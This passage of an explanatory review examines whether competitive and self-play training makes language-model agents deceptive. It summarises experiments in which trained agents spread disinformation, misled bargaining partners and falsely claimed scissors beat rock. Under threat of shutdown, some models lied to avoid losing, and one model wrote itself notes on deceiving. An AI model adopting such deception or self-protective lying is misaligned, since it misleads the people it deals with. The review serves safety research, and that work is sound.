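| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
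| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another misreported the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78.

The experiment's best-known figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, which means that the share of Qwen's posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. The increase is real, but more than 95% of the posts still passed the check, and Llama's posts became more accurate. Some of the other headline comparisons are misleading because they pair results from different training methods. El and Zou pair a 4.9-point gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain came from Llama and the rise from Qwen. They also pair a 6.3-point gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, both from Llama.

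Dishonesty sometimes increased without bringing more success. After the simpler training, Qwen's sales pitches won 50.1% of comparisons with the untrained model's, practically a tie, but the share with false claims rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Training a model on its own writing might make it less careful whether or not the writing wins. To test this, researchers could train a copy on a randomly chosen version from each pair. If the copy became just as inaccurate, competition wouldn't be the cause.

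In a separate test, real people preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This suggests a seller would have a reason to train a model this way. But the rival during training was only a second draft by the same model, and the audience never learned to recognise exaggeration, so the experiment tests the pursuit of approval more than an arms race.

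*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, a follow-up from August 2026, gave agents more time and real counterparts. Language models competed in a long business simulation and could email one another. An automatic classifier flagged 12.6% of their 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly for false statements of fact that the agents could have checked. The experiment wasn't designed to provoke such behaviour. Agents were more likely to send misaligned emails when their stock was low or after receiving one themselves.

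The low-stock result resembles the effect of scarcity in Gathering, and the response to misleading emails suggests that dishonesty can spread. But the rate of misleading emails fell as the simulation went on, the opposite of the "race to the bottom" that El and Zou fear. More capable models were no more or less likely to send misleading emails. These results come from one simulated setting, and only one person checked the classifier's judgements.

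*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents that improved their own strategies while competing settled on deception and came to justify it to themselves, in some cases denying that they had been dishonest.

### Honesty before and after self-play

Few studies measure an agent's honesty before and after it trains against itself. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, did so with a bargaining game. A buyer and a seller haggle over something like a bag of rice. The buyer has a maximum price, *b*, and the seller has a minimum, *s*. In each round, both send a message and name a price. If the buyer offers at least as much as the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint, *p*. The seller's reward is then

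(*p* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*),

and the buyer's reward is (*b* − *p*)/(*b* − *s*). If the buyer would pay up to $2 and the seller would accept $1, a price of $1.80 earns the seller 0.8 and the buyer 0.2. If they make no deal, both get zero. The reward doesn't mention lying, but a seller can earn more by convincing the buyer that its minimum is $1.70.

GPT-5.2 scored honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (fully helpful even against the agent's own interest). A score of 2 meant keeping secrets without lying. Five off-the-shelf models already averaged about 1.0 to 1.8, depending on the model, its role and what the other side knew. They rarely lied outright but often misled the other side.

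Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B to bargain against itself, using two versions of reinforcement learning. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 points with the first version and 0.43 with the second. The buyer's honesty didn't change significantly with the first version and fell by 0.12 with the second. Self-play also led the pair to close fewer deals and, when only one side knew both limits, to lose up to 14% of the possible gains from trade.

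Training only one side against an unchanging partner also reduced honesty, by 0.35 points for buyers and up to 0.72 for sellers, so an agent can become less honest even when its partner isn't learning. These scores don't prove that self-play does less damage, because they come from games in which the trained side knew both sides' limits.

The experiment used one small model with its written reasoning turned off. Its agents had no memory of earlier bargains, so they had no reputation to protect. As a result, the study can't show whether a model trained to haggle would become less honest in other work, or whether repeated dealings would have kept it honest.

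### Rewarding cooperation

One reply to these findings is that the agents learned selfishness because researchers rewarded it, and could be rewarded for cooperation instead. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of reward in a game called Trust-and-Split.

Two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange messages, then each says how many coins it wants. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests.

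The two players score highest together if they reveal their hands honestly and give every coin to the player who values the coins more. That produces 100 points per round, or an average of 50 each if both players get the coins equally often. If both always ask for all ten coins, each gets five. Those five are worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5 each.

In ordinary self-play, where each player earned only its own points, the models scored 27.5. They told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins, so they had learned to be greedy but not to lie. A model did learn to deceive when Piche and colleagues trained it against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model. The smaller model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger one accepted this.

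Rewarding both players for their combined score raised the average to 49.9. But when these cooperative agents played against greedy ones, they earned 17.5 points per round while the greedy agents earned 50.6.

Piche and colleagues got a better result with a method called Advantage Alignment, which teaches agents to return good or bad treatment. In simplified form, it strengthens or weakens an action according to

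*A*₁ + *βA*₂*S*.

Here *A*₁ measures how much better than usual the agent does after the action, and *A*₂ measures the same for its partner. *S* sums up how well the agent has done so far, with recent results counting more, and *β* sets how much this history matters. Suppose *β* = 1 and the agent gives up coins, with *A*₁ = −0.5 and *A*₂ = 0.5. If the agent has been doing well, with *S* = 2, the total is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, and training makes generosity more likely. If it has been doing badly, with *S* = −2, the total is −0.5 − 1 = −1.5, and generosity becomes less likely.

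Agents trained this way averaged 41.6 points with one another. Against greedy agents, they averaged 26.2 points to their opponents' 30.0. They also took advantage of partners that always cooperated. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents, and the method failed on another family of models. Training also requires measuring how well every agent is doing, which would be difficult if the agents belonged to rival companies.

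Other work shows that designers can reward good conduct. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) reports that a model with nine billion parameters, trained to keep simulated markets stable and detect fraudulent sellers, did better on those goals than leading general-purpose models. The model trained against fixed opponents, though, and may not cope with ones that adapt.

Competition can make a model safer. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), an attacker looks for prompts that produce harmful answers while a defender learns to refuse them. Defenders that trained only against fixed attacks soon stopped nearly all of those attacks but did poorly on unfamiliar tests. Defenders that trained against an improving attacker were more robust. But the defender wins this contest by behaving well, and few of the games that might build general intelligence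 would be won that way.

### Whether harmful play stays inside the game

People who bluff at poker don't usually lie to their doctors, and agents might likewise confine deception to games. Just telling a model that it is in a contest doesn't seem to make it lie much. In *Lying to Win* (2026), three models never deceived in the basic version of a game, and the highest rate of deception was 1.3% when the instructions defined winning and losing. Under a threat of shutdown for losing, the rate reached 27% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42% for a large Qwen model, but stayed at zero for GPT-4o. These models hadn't been trained to win the game, though, so the experiment can't show whether practice would have made lying a habit.

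Other evidence suggests that habits learned in one setting can spread to others. El and Zou cite work by Jan Betley and colleagues in which models trained on a narrow set of unsafe examples became harmful or deceptive in unrelated situations, though those models had no opponents. *Triadic Werewolf* (2026) describes how DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote itself notes on how to deceive after playing a hidden-role game. The paper warns that the same process could produce deceptive instructions for use elsewhere, but it doesn't test whether those instructions would work.

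The most relevant result comes from He and colleagues. After their model practised hidden-role games, it lied outright less often in an assistant's role, but evaded or concealed more. Its behaviour therefore changed outside the game, though the change came mostly from practice against a fixed opponent and isn't a clear loss of honesty.

None of these studies tests Ngo's central claim. To test it, researchers would have to train agents to hoard resources among rivals, briefly train them for a job in which hoarding is forbidden, and then see what they do when hoarding seems safe. Inspecting the agents' internal workings might also help, because an agent that was pretending could recognise the test and behave well.

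Piche and colleagues trained language models through self-play on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. All the models started out more cooperative than purely greedy players, but a fairly short period of training made them greedy. Later training can therefore change ingrained behaviour, at least within the game. If it can remove competitive habits as easily, Ngo's worry is weaker. But the models may have kept their cooperative habits for other situations, just as his chief executive might keep its old goal.

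Funding for such research is increasing. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* announced up to $10 million from the company and its partners for work on how large groups of agents behave and how to control them.

### Whether rivals are to blame

Agents can also learn bad habits without competing against anyone who learns. The bargaining models became less honest with a fixed partner, and the models that wrote sales pitches learned bad habits with only an audience and a second draft. The reward seems to have mattered more than the rival in both cases. Ngo accepted a version of this point, since he thought a difficult environment could shape an agent's motives much as other agents do.

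A rival that learns could still make the habits broader. A seller that trains against a fixed buyer needs only one trick that works on that buyer. If the buyer learns to see through it, the seller has to find another, and after many rounds it may become good at deceiving buyers in general. The model trained by He and colleagues fits the fixed-buyer case, since it got better at hiding its role only from the opponent it trained against.

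That narrowness limited both the harm the model could do and what it had learned. Supporters of multi-agent training hope that improving opponents will force a model to develop more general skills. In a hidden-role game, an improving opponent might have forced this model to develop a more general skill at deception.
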